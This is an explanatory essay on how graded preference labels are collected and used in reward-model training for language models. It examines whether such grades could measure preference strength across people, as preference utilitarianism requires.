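# Preference-strength labels in reward learning and the comparison of intensity between people

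## From comparing two answers to adding up preferences

Preference-strength labels are a kind of training data for AI systems. A person, called a rater, reads two answers that a language model has written to the same request, picks the better one, and states how much better it is. The rater usually does this by choosing from a few ordered phrases, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and the chosen phrase is called a grade. Developers may discard the grades or use a training method that turns stronger grades into larger numbers.

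Grades also bear on an older problem in moral philosophy and economics. Preference utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one that satisfies people's preferences most in total, with stronger preferences counting for more. Calculating that total requires knowing how strong each preference is and how the strengths of different people's preferences compare. Grades are reports of preference strength, and companies gather them in large numbers, so one might ask whether they could provide this information.

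### How comparisons train a reward model

Raters' judgments reach a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI established this recipe with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers now combine it with other methods, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and RLHF mostly shapes style and the subtler qualities of an answer. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives the example of two models that each write a short poem about an optimistic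 goldfish. There is no answer key for such a poem, but a reader can still say which of the two is better.

To get from such choices to numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden positive strength *p* and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at A's share of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as *e* raised to the power of a reward *r*, which may be any number, the formula becomes:

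P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The last expression is the logistic function of the reward gap, r_A − r_B. When the gap is 0, the chance that the rater prefers A is 50%. When it is 1, A's strength is about 2.72 times B's, so the chance is 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it. The formula therefore allows for raters who waver or make mistakes, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats it as a model of how a noisy human labeller produces answers.

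The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For each comparison, training computes a loss, a penalty that it then tries to reduce:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Suppose the reward model currently scores poem A one unit above poem B. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. The push on the gap between the scores equals the probability the model gave to the poem the rater did not choose, so it is 0.27 if the rater chooses A and 0.73 if the rater chooses B. A choice that the model already predicted with confidence therefore changes it very little.

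The comparisons don't record the size of the gap between two scores, so it has to be inferred from how often each answer wins. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two poems and 73 choose A. The average loss is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing A is also 73%, which corresponds to a gap of the natural logarithm of 73/27, or 0.99. A more lopsided split produces a wider gap, whatever made the raters agree. In practice, there aren't a hundred raters for every pair, so a reward model fits one scoring rule to many comparisons of different texts, and its gaps reflect how often responses with similar features won.

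This plain version of the loss does not use grades. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A rater who found poem A slightly better and a rater who found it far better then contribute identical data points.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 4 and 3 predict exactly the same choices as rewards of 104 and 103. Because raters compare only responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for every prompt would not change any prediction either. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends judging the model by how well it predicts comparisons it was not trained on and by what happens when developers train with it. Doubling the rewards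 does change the predictions. Rewards of 8 and 6 predict an 88% chance for A, compared with 73% for rewards of 4 and 3. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary, but one unit has a definite meaning, which is the gap at which raters pick the better-scoring response 73% of the time.

The size of the gap between scores starts to matter in the third step. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes the words of that response more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was poor. In the simplest algorithms the push is proportional to how far the score lies above or below the average, so a response three units above average gets three times the push of one that is one unit above. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of the original, but a higher reward can outweigh more of that penalty.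 (Direct Preference Optimization, a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model from the pairs themselves.) *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that developers fit the reward to predict comparisons but then use it to train the language model, which may make the resulting model worse.

The same survey describes the approach as assuming a human utility function that can double as a reward. Lambert objects to that step. He argues that preferences are relational and unstable, since they shift with context and framing, while a reward is a single signal that an algorithm maximises. He accepts that converting preferences into rewards made the optimisation tractable, but he blames the conversion for many of the biases in RLHF. The Bradley-Terry formula does not settle whether a reward measures how much people want something, because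 it can predict choices without any claim about satisfaction. Reading a reward gap of 2 as twice as much satisfaction as a gap of 1 requires a further argument.

### What a preference utilitarian adds up

Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, divide utilitarianism into three claims: that we should choose actions by their consequences, judge consequences only by people's welfare, and do so by adding up the welfare of everyone concerned. Versions of the theory differ over what welfare is. Nineteenth-century utilitarians defined it as pleasure and the absence of pain. The economist John Harsanyi, in his chapter of the same volume, defines it by each person's preferences and calls the result preference utilitarianism. He bases this on a principle he calls preference autonomy: in deciding what is good or bad for someone, the ultimate criterion can only be that person's own wants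 and preferences.

Harsanyi distinguishes manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or a passing emotion, from true preferences, which a person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a clear head. He includes only true preferences in his sum, and leaves out those that spring from sadism, envy or malice. A rater's choice is a manifest preference. Someone who calls a fluent answer "significantly better" without noticing that it gets a drug dose wrong has reported a strong preference, but would probably drop it on learning of the error.

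Leave that difficulty aside and suppose that every preference is well informed. The utilitarian sum is then:

W(x) = U_1(x) + U_2(x) + … + U_n(x)

Here U_i(x) is a number for how well option x satisfies person i's preferences, and the best option is the one with the largest W. Knowing what each person prefers to what is not enough to find it. Take two people, Ana and Ben, who use the same chatbot, and a developer who must decide whether it should give short or long answers by default. Ana prefers short answers and Ben prefers long ones. A vote is a tie, and so far the sum could come out either way. Now give each of them numbers, and then multiply Ben's by three:

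| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Ben × 3 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 7 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 19 |
| Long answers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

With the original numbers, short answers win by 11 to 10. Multiplying Ben's numbers makes long answers win by 20 to 19, although Ben still prefers long answers and Ana's numbers haven't changed. Ana loses 2 if the answers are long and Ben loses 1 if they are short, so multiplying Ben's numbers by any factor above 2 reverses the result. Adding the same amount to both of Ben's numbers doesn't affect the result. If each rises by 100, the totals become 111 and 110, and short answers still win by 1.

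Learning how Ben feels about other answers, such as those of medium length, would not identify the right factor, because any positive factor preserves the order of his options and the relative spacing between them. Suppose medium sits exactly halfway for him, at 4.5. Tripled, his three numbers are 12, 13.5 and 15, and medium is still exactly halfway.

Measurement theory has names for these degrees of information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines them by which changes to the numbers preserve the information. On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the numbers in the same order is allowed. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they give the order of the runners but not the winner's margin in seconds. On an interval scale, which economists usually call cardinal, one can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant,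 as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On this scale, it is meaningful to say that one difference is twice another. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one can only multiply by a positive constant, as when converting centimetres to inches, and it is meaningful to say that one plank is twice as long as another.

Even if Ana and Ben each had a perfect interval scale, we could not meaningfully add their utilities, because each scale can be multiplied by a different positive number and still represent the same preferences. Harsanyi (2008), in the dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that a utilitarian sum requires everyone's utilities to be in the same units, though their zero points need not coincide. He also thinks people compare utilities across individuals in ordinary life. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will ask which friend would enjoy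 it most, which requires comparing the intensity of one friend's enjoyment with another's. Many economists and philosophers have denied that such comparisons mean anything, since nobody has direct access to another person's mind.

A more basic objection would remain even if the measuring problem were solved. Sen and Williams grant, for the sake of argument, that a thing matters only if somebody wants it, but they argue that its importance still need not grow with the strength of the want. In their example, Mr A would rather not read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. They see no reason why the second desire should have more moral weight because it is stronger, since it concerns her reading and not his. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice would cover some such cases, but not one in which Mr A sincerely believes that the book will harm her. For a preference utilitarian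 who is unconvinced by this objection, strength remains the right thing to measure, and the only problem is how to measure it.

### Grades as measurements

Plain comparisons, like votes, don't record how strong a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that ignoring strength may be reasonable in elections, but suggests that a planner who ranks outcomes by how well people fare may be justified in using richer information. A developer who sets a chatbot's behaviour for a large public is in some ways closer to the planner, and grades of preference strength are the obvious richer information to use.

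Preference-strength labels carry more information than choices, which give only the order within each pair. A rater who calls one poem "significantly better" than another, and one summary "slightly better" than another, has also ranked the two differences in quality. But the labels only rank these differences. A developer who codes three successive grades as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the steps between them are equal, but 1, 2 and 10 would fit the rater's words just as well.

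The coding involves a second assumption when there is more than one rater. If "significantly better" counts as 3 whoever says it, then training treats Ana's 3 and Ben's 3 as the same quantity, and the developer has in effect chosen a factor of one for the table above. But Ben may say "significantly better" when he barely minds, or only in the rare case where he minds a great deal. Do grades give each preference a strength in a unit that Ana and Ben share, as the utilitarian sum requires?

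## What raters are told the grades mean

To find out what a grade measures, one can start with the options raters see on screen and the written guide that most projects give them for choosing among those options. These differ across five published projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to talk to a chatbot and choose between two replies at each turn. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons to train a chat model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA released about 7,000 graded pairs together with the raters'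 guidelines. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues followed with more than 40,000 pairs, including programming questions and prompts in 13 languages other than English.

| Project | What the rater chooses from | What the developers did with the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Nine points, from confident that one summary is better to confident that the other is | Trained on the direction only; used confidence to select data for checking the reward model |
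| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness and harm | The more helpful reply or, in a separate task, the more harmful one | Released data that record which reply the rater picked |
| Touvron and colleagues, Llama 2 | One response, plus "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" | Made the reward model separate strongly graded pairs more widely |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | "Much better", "better" or "slightly better" in either direction, or "neither response is valid" | Compared a loss that ignores strength with two that use it |
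| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | The same seven options | Averaged several raters' grades; left pairs that averaged to zero out of training |

A Llama 2 rater wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, and had to pick one before grading the difference. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA combined the choice and the grade in one question, with three grades in favor of each response, coded from −3 to 3. A seventh option was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences.

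OpenAI's nine-point scale resembles the others, but raters used it to state how confident they were that one summary was better, not how much better it was. A rater can be certain that one of two nearly identical summaries is better because the other has a typo, or unsure which of two contradictory answers is correct even though one must be far worse. For quality control, Stiennon and colleagues worked out how confident each rater had to be for their choices to match the researchers' own 80% of the time. They used only choices above that level to pick the best reward model. They did not filter the training data, because low-confidence choices still improved the reward model, though less than high-confidence ones did.

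The lowest Llama 2 grade, "negligibly better / unsure", combines strength and confidence. A rater who finds two answers equally good gives the same grade as one who cannot tell which of two very different answers is right. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a general way to train on graded comparisons, defines a middle level that also covers both rough equality and uncertainty. These cases differ for a utilitarian sum, because the first rater has reported a preference of almost no strength, while the second has not reported how strong their preference is.

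### NVIDIA's rules for each grade

Among these projects, NVIDIA's defined the grades most fully. A HelpSteer2-Preference rater first scored each response on five-point scales, one for helpfulness and four for other qualities, then graded the pair and wrote a justification. Wang and colleagues told raters to weigh, in order of priority, whether a response follows the instructions, whether it is correct, how well it is formatted and how clear it is. If the prompt asks for a five-day surfing trip to Portugal, the rater should check that the response contains an itinerary, covers five days in Portugal and includes plenty of surfing. Raters who were unsure of a fact were supposed to look it up.

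"Slightly better" is for two responses that are about equally appropriate, where the difference is minor or "a matter of personal preference". They must not differ in correctness or in how well they follow the instructions. The example in the guidelines is two accurate explanations of photosynthesis, one with better formatting and a few more facts.

"Better" is for a clear difference when the worse response is still acceptable. It also covers pairs in which both responses have faults, such as a misleading answer and a wrong one. The example for this grade is less clear-cut. It compares two short paragraphs on the benefits of renewable energy that differ mainly in emphasis, and the sample justification is only that "one could consider" the first better because it has extra information about the transition to renewables. Another careful rater might have called the first "slightly better".

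Raters are told to choose "much better" when only one answer is correct, when only one follows all the instructions, or when one is much easier to read. In the example, the prompt asks for four ways to increase oxygen emissions, labelled with lower-case letters starting from d. One response complies, while the other uses capital letters and recommends exercise, which consumes oxygen.

These rules tie each grade more to the kind of difference between two answers than to its size. Differences of taste go at the bottom of the scale, clear differences in presentation in the middle, and differences in correctness at the top. A correct answer would be "much better" than one with the wrong release year for a film or one with a wrong formula in a payroll spreadsheet, although only the second mistake could leave people unpaid.

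Wang and colleagues partly addressed this when they revised the rules for HelpSteer3-Preference. Raters should no longer give the top grade because of a single mistake unless it is major, and they should judge mistakes by their overall impact instead of counting them. For example, suppose a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should prefer the first because the user asked for the winner.

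The revised rules also tie the grades to the helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. "Slightly better" is for a difference of at most 1 point, "better" for 1 or 2, and "much better" for 2 or more. The ranges overlap, so a rater who scores two responses 4 and 3 may call the first either "slightly better" or "better". A rater may also use "much better" both for scores of 5 and 3 and for scores of 5 and 1, although the second difference is twice as large on the helpfulness scale.

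### Whose preference a grade describes

Under rules like these, a grade measures how much better one response is by the guidelines' definition of quality, not how strongly the rater feels. Suppose a rater who hates rhyme compares two competent poems, one rhymed and one not. If the prompt didn't specify, the rules treat rhyme as a matter of personal preference and allow only "slightly better". The same rater may not care when a film came out, but must grade the answer with the right year "much better". Someone who adds up these grades as strengths of preference would give the film's date three times the weight of the rhyme, even though the rater cares only about the rhyme.

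The rules can even make a rater's label contradict their preference. Suppose that Ana, who likes short answers, and Ben, who likes long ones, both rate answers for HelpSteer2-Preference, and they compare two that are equally correct and clear and differ only in length. The guidelines tell raters to prefer the shorter response when everything else is tied, so both should call it "slightly better". Ben's label is then the opposite of what he wants, and Ana's would be the same however strongly she preferred short answers. The developer, who wanted to know how long a chatbot's answers should be, would see the two raters agree.

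The instructions for written justifications fit this reading. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters must open with a sentence of the form "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" and must avoid first-person statements such as "I think that". Raters for the earlier HelpSteer2 dataset had more freedom in how they wrote, but still wrote mostly about quality. When Wang and colleagues had a language model sort those justifications by topic, it found helpfulness in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, and stylistic qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness in only 5.9%. This is weak evidence about what moved the raters, since people who have read the guidelines know which reasons count, but it does suggest that they understood what they were supposed to report.

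In other projects, the gap between a label and a preference is even clearer. Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour from the chatbot and then picked the more harmful of two replies, so their choices record which one they judged worse. Touvron and colleagues wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and give bomb-making instructions as an example of a response that could be helpful but unsafe. A rater could grade such a response "significantly better" than a refusal under the helpfulness guidelines and "significantly worse" under the safety guidelines, without any change in what that rater wants.

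A defender of grades can reply that none of this matters much, because the preferences worth counting are those of the people who will use the chatbot. A rater's dislike of rhyme only reflects who happened to take the job. On this view, the guidelines put correctness above formatting because users lose more from a wrong answer than from an ugly one, and a conscientious rater who follows them estimates how much a difference matters to the person asking. The HelpSteer3 guidelines, for example, base one penalty on how much the user loses. If a prompt is in Chinese, raters should take off 2 helpfulness points if the response is in English but 4 if the response is in Japanese, because the guidelines assume that the user can read English.

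Harsanyi's exclusion of ill-informed preferences strengthens the reply, since a user who has just asked a question usually lacks the relevant facts. A rater who checks them may come closer to what the user would want on reflection than the user's first reaction does. The raters for the Anthropic and Llama 2 data also held the conversations themselves, and Bai and colleagues mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. These raters' judgments are closer to an ordinary user's than those of an NVIDIA rater, who reads a stranger's prompt from a public collection of chats.

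The reply works best where users want the same thing. Nearly everyone who asks for a formula wants one that works, so a larger difference in quality probably means a larger loss for the average user. The reply fails where users want different things. If half of them are like Ana and half like Ben, the length of an answer may matter a good deal to everyone, yet the guidelines treat it as a tie-breaker worth the lowest grade. The grades also leave out some of the highest-stakes cases, because HelpSteer3 raters skip any prompt that asks for medical, legal or financial advice. And even a good estimate of what a typical user loses doesn't show how strongly any particular person feels, which a preference utilitarian needs to know for each term of the sum.

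### The same words in different weeks

A grade also depends on which two responses the rater sees. Touvron and colleagues gathered their comparisons in 14 weekly batches, the first with about 5,600 pairs and the last with about 249,000. Over these batches, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" grades rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" fell. They attribute the change to improvements in the model, because they drew each batch's responses from the latest versions and raters more often had to compare two good, similar answers.

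If this is right, the grades could have fallen without anyone's preferences weakening. A rater who joined in the last week would give lower grades on average than one who worked only in the first, even if the two cared equally about good answers. Anyone who read the average grade as a sign of how strongly a rater feels would wrongly conclude that the later rater cared less, when in fact the chatbot had improved.

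Other things also changed over the 14 batches. Meta's team asked raters to move from simple prompts to complex ones, and collected longer conversations over time. New raters kept joining, and existing ones gained experience. Harder prompts could narrow the gap between two responses if both fail, or widen it if only one succeeds. Raters may also have changed their standards, so that a difference they once called "slightly better" came to seem smaller or, after weeks of near-ties, larger. The trend in the grades is not enough to separate these causes.

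Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI checked whether raters' criteria shifted over time, though for choices and not for grades. In most batches, they included comparisons between a summary from an early model and one written by a Reddit user. Because the sources stayed the same, a change in how often raters preferred one kind would have meant that their criteria had changed. That preference rate stayed roughly constant. Developers could check grades the same way by including a fixed set of pairs in every batch and seeing whether "significantly better" became rarer for those pairs too.

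The NVIDIA data show a similar difference between groups of tasks. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the grades for general, science and programming prompts cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while those for multilingual prompts peak at no preference, as the grades in HelpSteer2-Preference did. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI, which managed the raters for the first three groups, may have trained them to give stronger judgments than the multilingual raters, who were managed by Translated. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations, and two models' responses tend to differ less on easy prompts.

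Neither conjecture is enough by itself. Scale AI also managed the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose grades peak in the middle, so its involvement alone doesn't produce strong grades. The programming prompts also came from ShareGPT, so using ShareGPT prompts alone doesn't produce weak grades. Both causes may be at work, along with differences in subject matter, and the grades aren't enough to work out how much each contributes. A "better" from one group of raters may reflect a larger difference in quality than a "better" from another group, or it may reflect firmer training or a different habit of speech.

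### Grades against separate scores

The raters for HelpSteer2-Preference also scored each response on its own, which allows a direct check on the grades. Wang and colleagues compared the grade for each pair with the difference between the two helpfulness scores and found a correlation of 0.90. The grades and scores are both averages over several raters, with outlying answers removed, so they are less noisy than any one person's judgments.

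The correlation of 0.90 between scores and grades supports treating grades as measurements less strongly than it seems to, because much of it comes from agreement about which response is better. About 22% of the pairs averaged out to no preference, 33% to "slightly better" and the remaining 45% to a stronger grade. With that distribution and the published standard deviation of 1.72, a measure that recorded only the winner or a tie would already correlate with the grades at about 0.92. The reported figure therefore shows that scores and grades nearly always favour the same response, but by itself it is poor evidence that they agree on how much better that response is.

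The breakdown by grade is better evidence that stronger grades go with larger differences in the scores. Wang and colleagues report that 58.0% of slight preferences went with a one-point difference in helpfulness, while 93.4% of strong preferences went with a difference of 3 or 4 points. The grades also record distinctions that the scores don't, since 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores still showed a preference for one response. However, 7.4% of all pairs showed no preference although their helpfulness scores differed by at least a point, which the researchers attribute to disagreements among raters that cancelled out in the average.

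The correlation between score differences and grades is evidence only that raters are consistent. The same people gave the scores and then the grades, and someone who has just scored two responses 4 and 1 is unlikely to call the first "slightly better". Both are also judgments of quality under shared guidelines, so they could correlate even if neither reflected a rater's private feelings. The correlation also can't show whether two raters attach the same strength to the same words, because a rater who exaggerates might do so in both the scores and the grades. A similar correlation for HelpSteer3-Preference would be even weaker evidence, since the rules require grades to match the difference in scores.

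In a more independent test, Touvron and colleagues trained one version of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model only on which response each rater chose, without the grades. They then measured how often it picked the same response as the rater on pairs it had not seen. Guessing would be right half the time. The model's choice matched the rater's on 79.1% of the pairs graded "significantly better", 66.9% of those graded "better", 59.8% of "slightly better" and 54.5% of "negligibly better / unsure". Touvron and colleagues also report that human raters agree with one another more often on pairs that differ more.

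The strong grades therefore mark differences that also show up in other people's choices, unlike the effects of a rater's passing mood. But the test detects only preferences that people share. If half the raters love rhyme and half detest it, a reward model that gives each poem one score can't predict their choices much better than chance, and their grades would look like noise on this measure however strongly they felt.

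## Loss functions that use the grades

Touvron and colleagues used the reward model in that test as a baseline for a version that also learned from the raters' grades, and other researchers have since proposed several more ways to use the grades. To see how the methods differ, suppose a rater has called poem A "significantly better" than poem B, and the reward model currently scores A one unit above B. Whatever the grade, the plain Bradley-Terry loss for this pair is 0.31, and the gradient that widens the gap has magnitude 0.27.

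### Subtracting a margin

Touvron and colleagues subtracted a number, the margin *m*, from the reward gap before computing the loss:

loss = log(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m))

The margin depends on the grade, and they tried two sets of values:

| Grade | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 |

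With the large margins, poem A's lead of 1 counts as a deficit of 2, so the loss rises from 0.31 to 2.13 and the push from 0.27 to 0.88. If the rater had said "slightly better", the margin would be 1, the loss 0.69 and the push 0.5. For "negligibly better / unsure", the margin is 0 and the formula reduces to the plain loss.

The margin shifts the loss curve by *m*, so the loss becomes small only once the gap is well past the margin. With a margin of 3 in A's favour, the loss is still 0.69 and the push is still 0.5 when the gap reaches 3. At a gap of 6 the push has fallen to 0.05, but it never reverses, so the margin does not act as a target for the gap. Where the gap settles depends on the rest of training, such as how long it lasts and whether other raters preferred B.

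The choice of margins also sets the relative spacing of the grades. Both sets space the grades equally and give "significantly better" three times the margin of "slightly better". The large set is the small one multiplied by three, so comparing them tests how much influence the grades should have, but not how they should be spaced.

It is also unclear what rater behaviour the formula describes. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chances that a rater picks A and that they pick B add up to 100%. Read the same way, the margin loss gives each poem a 4.7% chance of winning when the margin is 3 and the gap is 0, which leaves 90.5% unaccounted for. Afsharrad and colleagues raise this objection to every method that adjusts the Bradley-Terry loss by hand. They argue that without a model of how people assign grades, developers have to choose the numbers by intuition, and choose them again whenever the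 grades change.

To see whether the margins helped, Touvron and colleagues measured how often each version of the helpfulness reward model picked the same response as the rater, in percent:

| Grade | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
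| All pairs | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The margins raise overall accuracy by half a point and help most on the pairs with the strongest grade, which Touvron and colleagues consider the most important ones for improving the chat model. Tripling the margins raises accuracy on those pairs by another 0.3 points but lowers it by 0.7 points on the near-ties. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch for testing, so the test set had at most 14,000 pairs. With that many pairs, chance alone would move an accuracy near 63% by about 0.4 points. All three versions were tested on the same pairs, so the differences between them vary less than that by chance, but the paper gives no error bars and the gain is small either way.

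Touvron and colleagues also found that adding the margins made the reward model's scores on the test set more extreme and split them into two clusters. Larger margins made the split sharper. They warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a change. The split also works against Meta's aim of using the grades to teach the model degrees of quality. If scores crowd towards two ends, a fairly good answer earns nearly the same reward as an excellent one.

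*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) describes the same trade-off. The best margin in that study let the model tell good responses from bad ones without penalising subtle differences too heavily. The researchers then removed the need for human grading by adjusting each margin according to the reward model's own confidence. A margin set this way may train a better reward model, but it no longer records how strongly anyone said they preferred a response.

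Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models and went back to the plain loss, after seeing "diminishing improvements after data scaling" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Raters still graded each preference on four levels, and Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses before training, so strength still influenced which pairs the model was trained on. A plausible explanation for the diminishing returns is that a model trained with the plain loss already learns the gaps between responses from how often responses with similar features win. Grades add most when comparisons are few, and less once there are enough to estimate those win rates well.

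### Multiplying the loss

Wang and colleagues, in their work on HelpSteer2-Preference, moved the number outside the logarithm and called the result the scaled loss:

loss = m × log(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Here *m* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". In the example with the poems, the top grade gives a loss of 0.94 and a push of 0.81. Including the pair three times in the training data would have the same effect. The grade therefore sets how much a comparison counts and doesn't directly affect how far apart the scores should be. If every pair in a dataset were graded "much better", all the losses would be 3 times as large as if every pair were graded "slightly better", but the best-fitting rewards would be the same.

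Wang and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this to a margin. One concerns pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In the example, the margin loss is 2.13 although the model scores A above B, and they worry that such a high loss could drive the model away from a correct prediction. For the pair itself this seems overstated, because both losses push towards a wider gap, which is the direction the rater chose, and the pushes are almost equal (0.88 with the margin and 0.81 with scaling). Any harm would have to come through other pairs that the same adjustment affects. The two losses differ much more on bad mistakes: if the model scored A three units below B, the push would be just under 1 from the margin loss, which is its maximum, and 2.86 from the scaled loss.

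The other reason is that Wang and colleagues expect raters to make more errors on slight preferences, where the better answer is less obvious, so giving these preferences less weight should limit the damage. The Llama 2 accuracies in the table above fit this explanation, since the model matched raters far less often on the weaker grades. They would also fit if weak grades often mark questions of taste on which people sincerely differ. NVIDIA's guidelines put matters of personal preference under "slightly better". To the extent that raters followed the guidelines, the scaled loss gives real preferences a third of the full weight because they are about taste.

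### Turning the grade into a probability

A soft label changes what the model is supposed to predict. The plain loss treats A's win as certain, whereas a soft label assigns it a probability *p* below 1 that depends on the grade:

loss = p × log(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)) + (1 − p) × log(1 + e^(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Afsharrad and colleagues credit this use of grades to 2024 work by Gunter and colleagues, who developed language models at Apple. They illustrate it with probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades from strongest to weakest. The push on the gap is *p* minus the model's current predicted chance of a win. For poem A, that is 0.95 − 0.73 = 0.22, slightly less than under the plain loss.

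Unlike a margin, a soft label sets a target for the gap. With a label of 95%, training widens the gap until it reaches 2.94, where the model predicts a 95% chance that A wins, and narrows it if it is larger. The targets for the other three grades are 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. A developer who wanted the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 to be the sizes of the gaps could use the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model gives to those gaps as labels, which are 95%, 88%, 73% and 50%.

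The table below gives the push on the gap for a pair with the top grade. A positive number means the push widens the gap, and a negative number means it narrows the gap.

| Current gap | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Scaled by 3 | Soft label of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

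Soft labels rely on stronger preferences being more predictable. This is often a reasonable assumption, but it fails for two summaries that differ only by a typo. Nearly every rater would pick the clean one and call it only slightly better, so a soft label of 0.65 would train the model to predict that 35% of people would choose the one with the typo.

### Offsets in direct preference optimisation

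Direct Preference Optimization has no separate reward model, but its formula implies a reward for each response. This reward is a constant, β, times the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model is to write the response than the frozen original was. If β is 0.1 and training has made the model 20 times likelier to write poem A and half as likely to write poem B, the logarithms are 3.00 and −0.69, so the implied reward gap is 0.1 × 3.69, or 0.37. The method applies the Bradley-Terry loss to this gap. As with a reward model, a developer can subtract a number, usually called an offset, from the gap or multiply the loss by a weight.

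Wang and colleagues tried both on their graded pairs, using the same 1, 2 and 3. They tested each resulting chat model on three benchmarks in which another language model judges the answers. On MT Bench, the judge marks answers out of 10. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, the score is how often the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference model's.

| Version | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
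|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Plain | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The researchers conclude that scaling works best and that modelling strength properly is therefore important. The scores are too close to support this. The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points and the Arena Hard scores have confidence intervals of nearly 3 points either way, so the three trained versions are indistinguishable on both. On MT Bench the scaled version leads the plain one by 0.08, but they also used that benchmark to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep.

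The choice of β may partly explain why the offset made so little difference. Wang and colleagues report a penalty setting, which normally plays the role of β in this method, and the best margin version set it to 0.001. At that value, the implied gap would reach 3 only if the logarithms differed by 3,000, far more than a model could manage on a response of a few hundred words without its output badly degrading. The gap therefore stays near 0, and the push stays near its starting value of 0.95 for the top grade, 0.88 for the middle one and 0.73 for the lowest. The offset then acts as a mild form of scaling.

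### Predicting the scores directly

A regression reward model learns from the separate scores that the HelpSteer2 raters gave each response, rather than from comparisons. Helpfulness scores run from 0 to 4, and the loss is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the rater's score. If the raters gave poem A a 4 and poem B a 1, and the model predicts 2.5 and 1.5, the loss is 1.5² + 0.5², or 2.5. Training pushes A's score up and B's score down, and the push on A is three times as strong because its error is three times as large. If the model predicted 5 for A, training would push the score back down.

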